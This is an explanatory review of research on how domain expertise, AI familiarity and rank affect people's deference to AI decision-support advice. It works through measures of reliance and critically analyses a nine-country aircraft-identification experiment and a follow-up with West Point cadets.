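# How expertise, rank and prior experience with AI affect deference to machine advice

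## What deference to a machine is and how it is measured

A decision-support system is software that recommends an answer or an action and leaves the decision to a person. Clinicians use such systems when diagnosing patients, judges when setting bail, and lenders when deciding whether to approve a loan. A person defers to the system if they adopt its recommendation in place of their own judgment, and overrides it if they keep or choose a different answer. Researchers have examined whether skill at the task, familiarity with AI, and place in a hierarchy explain why some people defer more readily than others. Comparing these explanations requires a clear definition of deference and of when it is a mistake.

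Many experiments use the judge-advisor system, in which a person answers, sees advice and answers again. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave participants a profile of someone and asked them to choose between two possible predictions and rate their confidence on a seven-point scale. Participants then saw an AI's prediction with an explanation, and made their prediction and rated their confidence again. Comparing the first and second answers measures how far the person relied on the AI.

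In much real work, the recommendation is already on the screen when the person opens the case, and nobody records what they would have thought without it. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, call this the concurrent design, and the answer-advice-answer version the sequential design. The sequential design isolates the effect of the advice, but people may anchor on their first answer. The concurrent design is closer to how many workplaces operate, but researchers using it cannot tell whether a person deferred to the advice or would have given the same answer without it.

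Deference also differs from trust, because trust is an attitude towards a system and deference is something a person does in a particular case. People may follow a system they distrust when they are short of time, or overrule one they trust when they feel sure of themselves. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* and warn that people can report high trust in a system simply because it tends to agree with them. Trust surveys are therefore weak evidence about who will follow wrong advice.

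### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and appropriate reliance

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, define automation bias as a tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations. The natural standard for over-reliance is accuracy, meaning that a person relies on the machine more than its accuracy warrants. In an older definition by Mosier and colleagues, which *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes, people treat the machine's cue as a "heuristic replacement" for looking at the evidence themselves. This leads to commission errors, in which the person acts on a wrong cue, and omission errors, in which the person fails to act because the machine gave no cue.

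Omission errors are easy to overlook because nothing visible happens. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* describes an experiment in which participants prescribed drugs with software that raised alerts about dangerous orders. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%. When the software was wrong, errors rose by 86.6%, partly because participants obeyed false alerts and partly because they missed errors the software hadn't flagged. They missed 28.7% more prescribing errors when the software failed to raise an alert than participants in a control condition with no software. The software gave no false information about the drugs in those cases, so its presence alone apparently made people check less.

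Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, in which people reject machine advice that is right or better than the alternative. Raees and Papangelis link it to people's confidence in their ability to decide unaided and to a settled view that the machine's advice is inferior. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

For a decision with two possible answers, this gives four outcomes.

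| | Person follows the advice | Person overrides the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Right decision (appropriate reliance) | Wrong decision (the error that algorithm aversion produces) |
| **Advice is wrong** | Wrong decision (commission error) | Right decision (appropriate reliance) |

An omission error fits in the lower left cell if the machine's silence counts as advice that no action is needed. When there are more than two possible answers, the lower right cell can include errors, because a person can reject the machine's wrong answer and pick another wrong one.

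The table classifies decisions by outcome and does not show why people made them. A person in the lower left cell may have deferred to the machine or may have made the same mistake independently. A person in the upper right cell may dislike algorithms or may have misread the case. Automation bias and algorithm aversion are patterns over many cases, and establishing either one requires some evidence of what the person would have done without the machine's advice.

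### The switching rate and the weight of advice

When the experimenter has recorded a person's first answer, the simplest measure of deference is the switching rate. This is the share of cases in which the person changed to the machine's answer, out of those where their first answer differed from it.

Suppose someone judges 20 cases and at first disagrees with the machine in 8 of them. After seeing its advice, they switch to its answer in 6 of those 8, a switching rate of 75%. This rate doesn't show whether they were right to switch, so the 8 cases need to be split by whether the machine was right. Say it was right in 5 cases, and the person switched in 4 of them, and it was wrong in 3, and the person switched in 2. This person accepts right advice 80% of the time and wrong advice 67% of the time, which is fairly indiscriminate. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the same split under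 other names, scoring people on how often they adopt the AI's answer when only the AI is right and how often they keep their own answer when only they are right. A perfect judge would score 1 on both, while the person in the example scores 0.8 and 0.33.

Estimates on a numerical scale allow a finer measure, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

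If a person first estimates the distance between two towns as 200 km, is advised that it is 300 km, and settles on 240 km, the weight given to the advice is (240 − 200) / (300 − 200) = 0.4, meaning the person moved 40% of the way towards it. A weight of 0 means they ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it fully.

The ratio is unreliable when the advice is close to the first estimate. With a first estimate of 200 km, advice of 201 km and a final estimate of 210 km, the weight would be 10, which is meaningless. Researchers therefore clean the data, and how they do so can change the results. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) drops rounds in which the gap was under five units and limits all ratios to the range from 0 to 1. On that measure, people gave a company's AI a weight of 0.38, a personal AI 0.41 and a human expert 0.44. A second method, which fits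 one weight to all rounds together and so lets large gaps count for more, produced 0.65 for the company's AI and 0.55 for each of the others, moving the company's AI from last place to first. Small differences in weight of advice between two groups of people are suspect for the same reason.

Like the switching rate, the weight of advice measures how much people change their answers, but not how good the advice was. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, found that people tended to put more weight on their own opinion than on an advisor's. Whether this is a bias depends on how good the advice was relative to the person's own first estimate, a comparison that a Bayesian account makes exact.

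### Why an override rate cannot reveal good judgment

An experiment on used-car prices shows how much information a single rate can leave out. For *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) recruited 240 people in Germany and Austria who had some experience of buying or evaluating used cars, excluding professional dealers and appraisers. Each participant looked at 16 listings with photographs, specifications and an asking price, and decided whether each price was reasonable or too high. The advice came from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Three independent car experts had determined the right answers beforehand, and the experimenters chose the listings so that the AI was right in exactly 75% of trials.

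Participants overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials. They overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so more than two thirds of overrides were mistakes. But correct advice was three times as common as wrong advice, so someone overriding at random would have been mistaken three quarters of the time. A fair comparison measures overrides of correct advice as a share of the trials with correct advice, and overrides of wrong advice as a share of the trials with wrong advice.

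| | Share of all trials | Followed | Overridden | Override rate within the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Advice right** | 75% | 54.2% | 20.8% | 20.8 / 75 = 27.7% |
| **Advice wrong** | 25% | 15.3% | 9.7% | 9.7 / 25 = 38.8% |

Participants rejected wrong advice somewhat more often than right advice, 38.8% against 27.7%. This 11-point gap suggests some limited ability to tell good advice from bad, but they still followed wrong advice in 61% of the trials where it appeared. Their final decisions were right in 63.9% of all trials, made up of 54.2% where they followed right advice and 9.7% where they rejected wrong advice. They would have been right in 75% of trials if they had always followed the advice.

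A reader could not have learned any of this from the 30.5% override rate alone. If an AI gives 75 right and 25 wrong recommendations in 100 trials, two people who each override it 30 times can end with very different results. One rejects all 25 wrong recommendations and 5 right ones, and makes 95 correct decisions. The other rejects 30 right recommendations and makes 45. Schoeffer and colleagues prove the general result, which implies that when an AI is right 75% of the time and people override it 30.5% of the time, final accuracy can lie anywhere between 44.5% and 94.5%. A person who could not tell right advice from wrong would average 59.75%. The car buyers' 63.9% is slightly above that and far below the 94.5% maximum.

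By the same algebra, behavior called "bias" can be the best strategy. Someone who cannot tell good advice from bad, and whose machine is right more often than not, does best by following it every time. This person will make every possible commission error, following the machine whenever it is wrong, and still outscore the car buyers. Frequent overriding helps only people who can tell good advice from bad.

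Accuracy alone can be just as misleading. Mishra and colleagues showed one group only the AI's overall verdict. A second group also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, each with an explanation. Accuracy was 61.8% in the first group and 66.9% in the second, mostly because the fuller display made people agree with the AI more often, which improves accuracy when the AI is usually right. The second group followed right advice more often (77.4% of the time against 67.8%) but overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%). The gap between the override rates for wrong and right advice was about 12 points in the first group and 13 in the second, so the fuller display did little to help people tell wrong advice from right.

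The advice in this experiment appeared together with the listing, so there are no first answers from which to compute a switching rate. Some of the people who "followed" the AI would have reached the same verdict alone. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a partial remedy for such data. A control group judges the same cases without AI, and the share of that group who disagree with the AI's answer shows how much the advice could have changed people's answers. The acceptance rate is the change that occurred divided by that share. This rate describes groups well enough, but it cannot identify which individuals deferred, which limits its use for studying what sort of person defers.

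### Expertise, AI background and rank

A moderator is a trait or circumstance that changes the size or direction of another factor's effect. Suppose wrong advice raises the rate of wrong answers from 20% to 50% among newcomers to a task, and from 20% to 35% among veterans. The increase is 30 percentage points for newcomers and 15 for veterans, so experience appears to moderate the harm.

Domain expertise, AI background and rank are distinct traits. Domain expertise is skill or long experience in the task itself, such as reading X-rays or pricing cars. AI background combines knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. Rank is a position in an organisation. A radiologist with thirty years' experience may never have used an AI tool, and a conscript with a computing degree may know a lot about AI but nothing about radar. Each trait may affect deference differently. Experts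 can form their own opinion and compare the advice with it. Yaniv found that more knowledgeable people discounted advice more, though that advice came from other people. People with an AI background may have a sense of where such systems fail. People of high rank have responsibility and are used to making decisions. Rank also affects deference between people, because the authority gradient makes juniors slower to challenge a senior.

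Outside the laboratory, these traits tend to occur together. Senior people are generally older and more experienced, and in many organisations they have probably had less contact with new tools, so a difference between ranks may have nothing to do with rank. In a hypothetical group of 100 junior and 100 senior officers, people with an AI background catch 60% of wrong advice, everyone else catches 30%, and rank has no effect. If 70 of the juniors but only 20 of the seniors have an AI background, the juniors will catch 51% of wrong advice and the seniors 36%. A study that recorded rank but not AI background would wrongly attribute this gap to seniority. This is an example of confounding, in which a trait that nobody accounted for produces a difference that is attributed to the trait under study. Confounding can also hide a real effect, if seniors gain about as much from their expertise as they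 lose from unfamiliarity with the tools.

Random assignment solves only part of this problem. In the car experiment, participants saw randomly assigned displays, so the displays caused the differences between the groups, within the limits of sampling error. Knowledge of cars was not randomly assigned. Participants rated their own familiarity with car prices on a five-point scale, and those with higher ratings were more likely to override wrong advice. But people who rate themselves highly may also be older, more confident or more contrary, so this correlation does not establish that familiarity made the difference. The ratings also did not predict the overall share of correct decisions, perhaps because the advantage was too small to show up when only a quarter of the advice was wrong, or because the same people also rejected more of the right advice.

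Bansak (2017), in *Estimating Causal Moderation Effects with Randomized Treatments and Non-Randomized Moderators*, separates two claims that are easy to run together. One is that a treatment has different effects in different groups, which a randomised experiment can establish by comparing the groups. The other is that the grouping trait is the reason, so that changing the trait would change the effect. If Y(t, s) is a person's outcome with treatment t and trait s, each either present (1) or absent (0), the causal claim is about the average of

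[Y(1,1) − Y(0,1)] − [Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)]

taken over the same people with and without the trait. No one can observe all four outcomes for anybody. Bansak shows that the usual methods, which compare subgroups or add an interaction term to a regression with control variables, do not in general recover this quantity when the trait was not assigned.

His alternative is to split the data by treatment instead of by trait. The researcher estimates the effect of the trait on the outcome within the treated group, adjusting for everything relevant that was measured, then does the same within the untreated group and subtracts one estimate from the other. Random assignment helps because it gives both groups the same mix of traits on average, but the method also requires two conditions that random assignment cannot guarantee. First, after adjustment, people with and without the trait must not differ in any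 unmeasured way that affects the outcome. Second, people of every relevant description must occur both with and without the trait. The second condition is very hard to meet when the trait is rank. An army has almost no 23-year-old colonels, for example, so adjusting for age cannot show how a 23-year-old colonel treats a machine's advice.

The effect of AI background is easier to test than that of expertise or rank, because experimenters can give a course on AI to a randomly chosen half of their participants and see whether deference changes. They can't randomly assign expertise or rank, which people acquire over years of practice and promotion. Few experiments recruit professionals, either. In 20 of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, so much of the most careful measurement of appropriate reliance concerns people with no professional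 stake in the task and little or no rank.

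## The nine-country aircraft experiment and familiarity with AI

Few people know much about AI, so it takes a large sample to find out whether AI background changes deference. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,016 adults in 2022, roughly 1,000 each from Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The samples represented each country's adults, except in Russia and China, where they represented urban adults. Horowitz and Kahn published the final version of the paper in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024.

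The researchers predicted that reliance on AI would follow a curve as familiarity with it increased. People with no AI background would be wary and reject its advice. People with a little would think they understood AI and follow its advice too readily. People with a lot would know where it tends to fail and rely on it about as much as it deserved.

### The task

Participants had to use the taper of an aircraft's wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They began with five practice rounds, with clear images, no time limit and immediate feedback. In the next ten rounds, they had either 10 or 7 seconds and part of the aircraft was hidden. The last five were harder than the first five. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) later gave the same task to cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They explain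 in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the harder images could hide one of the three features completely, so that nobody could check the advice by eye.

After each answer, a "team member" recommended identifying the aircraft as friend or enemy. The experimenters randomly varied three things: whether the advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether that advisor had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether the advice was right. Participants then kept or changed their first answer. In a ninth condition, they received no advice and could not change their answer.

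Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. This is lower than the switching rate, as defined earlier, would be, because it includes rounds in which the advisor agreed with the participant's first answer. The advice was right half the time, at random, so it must have contradicted the first answer in about half the rounds. If people rarely abandoned an answer that the advisor had confirmed, they switched in roughly 46% of disagreements.

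The advice was right half the time, which is no better than guessing in a choice between two options. Participants could not discover this, because feedback stopped after practice and they had only the description of the advisor to go on. Most of them were not much good at the task either. The average practice score was 2.65 out of 5, where guessing would give 2.5, and someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice. When Horowitz and Kahn write of over-reliance at some level of AI background, they mean that people at that level switched more than others did, which does not by itself show that switching hurt them.

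### The AI background index

The index combines three scores, each running from 0 to 1:

AI background = (1/5 × knowledge) + (2/5 × familiarity) + (2/5 × experience)

Knowledge is the score on two quiz questions about AI. Familiarity is whether people had heard about AI from friends or family, in the news or elsewhere. Experience covers programming, and whether people had used particular applications and recognised them as AI. Knowledge has the smallest weight because the quiz was so hard that only 25 of the 9,016 respondents answered both questions correctly.

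With these weights, someone who scored zero on the quiz but got the top score on the other two parts would still reach 0.8, so a high score is a sign of exposure more than of understanding. The average was 0.23, three quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31, and the highest score was about 0.9.

### The shape of the curve

A standard regression would fit a straight line, which can only rise, fall or stay flat. To allow for a bend, Horowitz and Kahn added the square of the index. If p is the probability of switching after AI advice and x is the AI background score, their model is

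log[p / (1 − p)] = constant + b₁x + b₂x² + controls

The controls include task difficulty, practice score, age, gender, education, political ideology, attitudes to AI and country. A positive b₁ with a negative b₂ produces a curve that rises and then falls. The researchers estimated b₁ at 1.289 (standard error 0.483) and b₂ at −1.547 (standard error 0.653), both statistically significant at the 5% level. They also fitted the same kind of curve to each part of the index separately.

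| Predicted probability of switching after AI advice | Lowest score | Peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI background index | 20% | 25% | 16% |
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |

All four curves rise and then fall, as predicted, but the changes are fairly small. The 16% for the overall index overstates the fall because it is the prediction for a score of 1, which nobody reached. At 0.9, around the highest actual score, the same coefficients give about 19%, which is almost exactly where the curve starts and only 5 points below the 24% predicted for a person of average background.

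It is less clear at what level of AI background deference peaks. The fitted curve peaks at x = 1.289 / (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42, so more than three quarters of respondents are in the range where deference rises with AI background. The raw averages, with no controls, peak at around 0.2 and fall beyond about 0.31. On the fitted curve, a little more AI background makes someone who scores 0.35 slightly more deferential, but on the raw averages it makes them slightly less so.

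The "levelling off" at high levels of background also comes from the raw averages. A squared term cannot produce a plateau, because the curve keeps falling once it turns. A significant negative b₂ shows only that the rise slows. Showing that deference falls again would require many people beyond the peak, and there are few. With a standard deviation of 0.15, a score of 0.6 is already about two and a half standard deviations above the average.

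The shortage is worst for knowledge. Four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so the 25 people with perfect quiz scores would have seen it in about 111 rounds in total. A switching rate of 16% would mean about 18 switches, with a margin of error of at least 7 percentage points. That is too imprecise to distinguish their rate from the 22% for people who knew least. The model's estimate for the top of the knowledge scale depends heavily on data from people with lower scores.

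A smaller problem concerns respondents with little AI background. The curve models use 26,214 of the 39,903 rounds with AI advice, apparently because many respondents did not answer the questions on political ideology or attitudes to AI. People who reply "don't know" when asked whether AI is dangerous or exciting probably have less AI background than most, so the analysis may have excluded some of the people whose wariness it was meant to capture.

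Even if accurate, a 20% switching rate at the bottom of the scale is weak evidence of algorithm aversion. These people switched less than others, but the advice they rejected was no better than chance. Stronger evidence would be that they rejected AI advice they would have accepted from a human analyst, but the fitted curves cover only the rounds with AI advice, so they can't show whether this happened.

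Testing the claim that people with the most AI background rely on AI appropriately requires separate evidence about right and wrong advice. Horowitz and Kahn offer some in an appendix. They calculated the share of corrections among switches that either corrected a mistake or spoiled a right answer. Among people who got fewer than three practice rounds right, this share rose with AI background from around 50% to nearly 70%. People whose first answers were right half the time would score 50% by switching indiscriminately, so 70% suggests some discernment. But the share also rises if people's first answers are worse, because they have more mistakes to correct, and the highest figure again comes from the few participants with the most AI background.

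### Difficulty, described competence and trust

Other influences on switching were about as large as that of AI background, and the evidence for most of them is firmer because the experimenters controlled them. People switched more often in the harder rounds than in the easier ones, by about 3.5 percentage points after AI advice and about 4 points after human advice. This is sensible, since a person who can see less of the aircraft has less reason to keep their first answer.

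Describing the advisor as thoroughly tested raised switching by about 1.7 points for the AI and 1.6 for the human analyst. People switched more often for the human when the advisor was well tested, but more often for the AI when the advisor was still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people expect an untrained analyst to make mistakes and consider even an unfinished algorithm safer.

Practice scores mattered more. People who got no practice rounds right switched their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% of the time for people who got all five right. High scorers switched about 20% of the time when the AI was described as well tested and 16% when it was described as in testing, while low scorers switched about equally often for both. Horowitz and Kahn use the practice score as a measure of self-confidence, which is reasonable because the average score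 was so close to guessing that much of the variation was probably luck. The people who did well had therefore gained confidence without necessarily having much skill.

The results on general trust are harder to interpret. Respondents rated seven statements, such as whether AI is sinister and whether it is on balance more accurate than humans. The description of the AI made little difference to people below the median on this scale, but people above it switched noticeably more often when the AI was well tested. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that trust makes people more likely to rely on AI. However, in the model that includes the AI background index, the coefficient on attitudes to AI is −0.274 and is significant only at the 10% level. If higher scores mean warmer attitudes, as they do on the trust scale, this suggests the opposite. It is safer to conclude that trust affects how people respond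 to information about a system but has no clear effect of its own once AI background is taken into account.

### Is this the Dunning-Kruger effect?

Horowitz and Kahn describe their curve as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, the finding that people with the least skill overestimate themselves the most. *Skill and self-knowledge* (McIntosh, Moore and colleagues, 2022) recounts one of the original studies, in which people in the bottom quarter on a logic test performed at around the 12th percentile but placed themselves at the 68th. Kruger and Dunning argued that judging an answer takes the same abilities as producing it, so people who lack those abilities make mistakes they can't recognize.

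In the aircraft experiment, deference rose and then fell as knowledge of AI increased. If the least knowledgeable people were the most overconfident, and overconfidence about AI led to deference, deference would have been highest among them and fallen from there. Later work by Sanchez and Dunning, *Overconfidence among beginners* (2018), better explains the initial rise. In four of its six studies, people learned tasks such as diagnosing invented "zombie diseases" from symptoms. Their confidence was modest at first, rose well ahead of their performance after a few cases, then levelled off before starting to rise again. This "beginner's bubble" accounts for low deference among people who know the least about AI and higher deference among those who know slightly more. The aircraft results show no second rise in deference to match the later rise in confidence, but the model used allowed only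 one bend and could not have detected it.

Many researchers doubt that the original effect reflects anything psychological. Suppose two students of equal ability both expect 60 marks in an exam, but one is unlucky and gets 50 while the other is lucky and gets 70. Ranked by score, the first looks like a weak student who overestimated by 10, and the second looks like a strong student who underestimated by 10, though both have the same insight into themselves. This is regression to the mean, and it arises because researchers use the same noisy score to rank people and to measure the error in their predictions.

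McIntosh and colleagues avoided the problem by using one set of puzzles to measure skill and another to measure performance and confidence. Among their 151 participants, the poor performers were rightly less confident than the good ones, and differences in self-insight did not produce the classic pattern. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, found that the limits of the scale also contribute to the illusion. A student who deserves 97 out of 100 has far more room to guess too low than too high, while a very weak student has far more room to guess too high. A model containing little besides random error and these limits closely fitted the exam predictions of 665 students in Moscow. The University of Bath's *New research turns the Dunning-Kruger effect on its head* reports that Dawson and de Meza corrected for randomness in both scores and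 predictions and found that the most able people were the most overconfident.

Some researchers still defend the Dunning-Kruger effect. In *Revisiting the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, Adamecz, Ilieva and Shure (2025) found it in a British birth cohort. They used models from earlier tests of the effect and measured ability with 18 tests taken between the ages of 5 and 16.

None of these statistical objections applies directly to the aircraft curve. The AI background score comes from a questionnaire and the switching rate from the aircraft rounds, so chance error in one does not automatically shift the other. The predicted switching rates run from 16% to 29%, far enough from 0% and 100% that the limits of the scale are not a major concern. Random error in the background score would normally flatten a hill-shaped curve rather than create one. The finding that people with middling AI background switched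 most could therefore hold even if the Dunning-Kruger effect is entirely an artefact.

On the Dunning-Kruger reading, a little knowledge of AI makes people overestimate how well they understand it, and this leads them to defer to it. The experiment measured knowledge and deference, but the published analysis doesn't compare how well people thought they understood AI with how well they did. It is just as possible that people who had read a few news stories about AI believed it was powerful, without overestimating their own expertise.

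Overconfidence can also reduce reliance on a machine. In *Knowing About Knowing*, Gaole He (2023) found that people who overestimated their own performance tended to rely on AI too little. A tutorial that corrected their self-assessment improved their reliance, though it could worsen the reliance of people who had underestimated themselves. The high practice scorers in the aircraft experiment fit this pattern because they switched less. The Dunning-Kruger explanation requires overconfidence about AI to increase deference and overconfidence about the task to reduce it. Both effects can occur together, but a study would have to measure both kinds of overconfidence to separate them.

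Careless respondents could also explain the peak in switching among middle scorers. Someone who clicks through an online survey without reading it would probably score near the middle of a questionnaire scale and change answers about half the time. If everyone else switched 20% of the time, one careless respondent in six among the middle scorers would raise the group's rate to 25%, the full height of the peak. Nothing published shows that this happened, but it would be easy to check. Careless respondents would abandon their first answer even when the advisor had agreed with it, and they would do so as often for a human analyst as for an AI. A peak that appeared only when an AI contradicted the participant would be much better evidence that AI background was responsible.

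### What has changed since 2022

The survey was done before the mass use of chatbots, when experience of AI meant writing code or realising that a familiar application used AI. Someone can now gain a lot of experience by talking to an AI every day, and see it make mistakes, without learning anything about how it works. People who get a given experience score today may therefore differ from those who got the same score in the survey.

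Kahn and colleagues, who needed the 2022 data as a comparison for their cadets, argue that the date matters little because recognising an aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology, and because they think the average person is still at an early stage of learning about AI. The first point is sound, but it concerns people's ability to do the task, not their willingness to accept a machine's advice. On the second, they accept that greater exposure since 2022 explains part of the cadets' higher scores on the index.

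If the fitted curve still held, wider familiarity with AI would barely change its predictions. Someone who moved from 0.2 to 0.4 on the index would go from about a 23% chance of switching to 25%. The greater uncertainty is whether the curve still has this shape, and whether it has the same shape outside a short online game in which a mistake has no consequences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

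*Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) describes people with moderate familiarity with AI as the best calibrated, while novices reject it and very heavy users risk relying on it too much. This nearly reverses the earlier aircraft result, in which the middle group deferred most and the top group was supposedly the best calibrated. The paper bases its pattern on earlier literature and has no new data, so it doesn't refute the experiment. Still, it offers a useful explanation for the heavy users' risk: they have had a lot of exposure to AI without learning how the systems fail.

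The separate curves for familiarity and knowledge give this idea some support. People with the highest familiarity scores were still slightly more likely to switch than those with the lowest (22% against 19%), while people with the highest knowledge scores were less likely to switch than those with the lowest (16% against 22%). Having heard a lot about AI and understanding it may have opposite effects, in which case an index that adds them together will hide both. A similar split appears in *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an experiment with a conversational assistant. People who rated their own AI literacy highly relied on the assistant more, whereas earlier work using objective tests had found less literate people to be more receptive to AI.

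The West Point study reused the aircraft task but did not test for a curve. Kahn and colleagues included AI background as a linear term in a model of who followed wrong AI advice in the easier rounds, and its coefficient was indistinguishable from zero (0.069, standard error 0.116). A linear term can be near zero when the true relationship rises and then falls, so this neither confirms nor contradicts the earlier result. The cadets' average score fits that result less well, because at 0.41 it is almost exactly where the 2022 curve peaks, yet they followed wrong advice less often than members of the public with lower scores. Kahn and colleagues had changed the index, weighting its three parts equally and counting technical degrees as experience, so the two scales do not match exactly. But if the cadets were near the peak, something other than AI background was reducing their deference.

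## West Point cadets on the same task

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education reduced the cadets' deference. They began with two opposite predictions. Officers might defer to machines more than civilians do, because speed matters in war and officers may know too little about AI to see its limits. Or they might defer less, because West Point teaches every cadet about military technology and cadets expect to use it in combat. In either case, the researchers expected cadets to reject correct advice less often than civilians. They illustrate the danger of that error with the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

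### The two samples

In May 2025, the director of a compulsory international relations course emailed 529 cadets, and 236 of them (44.6%) completed the survey in return for bonus points worth 0.1% of the course. Kahn and colleagues compared them with the 702 people across all nine countries in the 2022 survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. Both groups had the same task and the same descriptions of the advisors. The researchers measured errors only in the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

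Selecting civilians by age and education still left large differences between the groups.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| **Average age** | 22.8 | 22.1 |
| **Women** | 28% | 57% |
| **Education in science or engineering** | 59% | 36% |
| **Practice rounds right** | 77% | 52% |
| **AI background (0 to 1)** | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| **AI knowledge (0 to 1)** | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| **Trust in AI (0 to 1)** | 0.61 | 0.59 |

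### Following wrong advice

Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. The researchers estimated the probability of following wrong advice at 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for civilians (15.0% to 21.3%) after adjusting for AI background, attitudes to AI, practice score, age and sex.

The adjusted figures are about twice as high as the raw ones because they cover only rounds with wrong advice. The raw rates are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, and the advice was right in about half of those. Civilians followed wrong advice 143 times in 1,592 rounds, which is a rate of 18% if about 796 of those rounds had wrong advice. Cadets did so 20 times in 516 rounds, or about 8% of the roughly 258 with wrong advice. The adjustment itself therefore changed very little, and cadets were less than half as likely as civilians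 to follow wrong advice on either measure.

The gap is unlikely to be chance. The regression, which allows for repeated answers from the same person, covers 870 rounds and gives a coefficient of −0.937 for being a cadet (standard error 0.371). This is significant at the 5% level and means that cadets had about 60% lower odds of following wrong advice. Comparing the two raw rates gives a p-value below 0.001, but this overstates the evidence because it treats several answers from one person as if they came from several people. Cadets followed wrong advice only 20 times, which is too few to show much about which cadets did so.

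### Rejecting right advice

Cadets appeared to reject correct advice about as often as civilians did (44.4% of trials versus 45.1%). Kahn and colleagues conclude that whatever protected cadets from wrong advice did not make them more willing to accept correct advice.

But these rates must include rounds in which someone answered correctly, the AI agreed, and they kept their answer, so the rates cannot measure algorithm aversion alone. The AI's advice was right in only about half the rounds, so 45% of all rounds is about 90% of the rounds with right advice. Civilians whose first answers were right about half the time would have disagreed with right advice in only about half of those rounds, so they could not have rejected it in 90% of them.

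This matters because the cadets' first answers were probably right more often. Let T be the share of right-advice rounds that the researchers counted as rejections, and a the share in which the person's first answer was already right. If all of the latter count as rejections, the rate of rejection when the person and the AI actually disagreed is

(T − a) / (1 − a)

Using practice scores as a rough guide to a, this is (0.89 − 0.77) / 0.23, or 52%, for cadets and (0.90 − 0.52) / 0.48, or 79%, for civilians. Cadets may therefore have been considerably more willing to accept a correction. The estimate is very rough, since ten more or fewer right-advice rounds among the cadets would move their figure by about 15 percentage points. Neither this estimate nor the published rates establish whether cadets were less averse to algorithms than civilians or equally averse. For the same reason, the published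 rates do not support the researchers' further claim that both groups rejected right advice far more readily than they accepted wrong advice.

### Tested advisors and human advisors

Cadets paid more attention to how well tested the advisor was than to whether it was an AI.

| Rate of switching | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| **Advisor well tested** | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| **Advisor still in testing** | 4.6% | 11.4% |
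| **AI advisor** | 6.5% | 12.1% |
| **Human advisor** | 6.1% | 11.1% |

Elsewhere, Kahn and colleagues give overall switching rates of 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians, about twice the rates in the table. They do not explain the discrepancy, so the comparisons within the table are more reliable than the rates themselves.

Kahn and colleagues link the cadets' sensitivity to testing with West Point's aim of teaching "justified confidence", meaning trust that matches a system's accuracy. Preferring a tested advisor was reasonable, but it could not have helped the cadets tell right advice from wrong, because the advice was right half the time whichever description they saw.

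Skill at the task could produce the same sensitivity without any military education. High scorers in the 2022 survey also paid more attention to testing than low scorers did. People who can do the task have some reason to ask whether the advisor is better at it than they are, while people who are guessing may take any help. Those who don't read carefully may also miss the description.

Cadets switched from their first answers 46% less often than civilians after AI advice and 45% less often after human advice. AI education alone would have trouble explaining such similar reductions, because lessons about the weaknesses of AI should make cadets more cautious about AI in particular.

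### What the cadets had learned about AI

The cadets had also received less AI teaching than West Point's current program might suggest. The academy's *Advancing Military Leadership in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes a compulsory introductory course in computing, cyberspace and AI, but the course starts with the class of 2029, which had not yet arrived when the survey took place.

*Embracing the Future* (Grazier, 2025) describes what West Point taught a few months before the survey. All cadets took a basic computing course, usually in their first year, with lessons on the strengths and weaknesses of AI and its ethical and military consequences. Third-year cadets outside engineering and computer science learned the basics of implementing AI systems. A required philosophy course included a lab on the ethics of autonomous weapons.

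In spring 2024, instructors changed the final project of the computing course so that cadets had to create something with generative AI. One cadet used it to program a rat-hunting robot, and another had it compose and play half of a cello duet. The surveyed cadets were nearly 23 on average, so most had probably taken the course before this change. In any case, such projects teach people to collaborate with AI, which is different from practising how to check its recommendations and reject wrong ones.

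Broader military training is a more plausible cause than AI lessons alone. All cadets go through basic training and take classes such as "Introduction to Warfighting", which could teach them to trust their own observations under pressure. This would also explain why they resisted human advice. But the researchers did not identify any civilians with this training, so the regression cannot separate its effect from other differences between cadets and civilians. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training was responsible.

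### Skill as an alternative explanation

Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, while civilians got 52% right, barely better than guessing. That difference alone would give the two groups good reason to treat the same advice differently.

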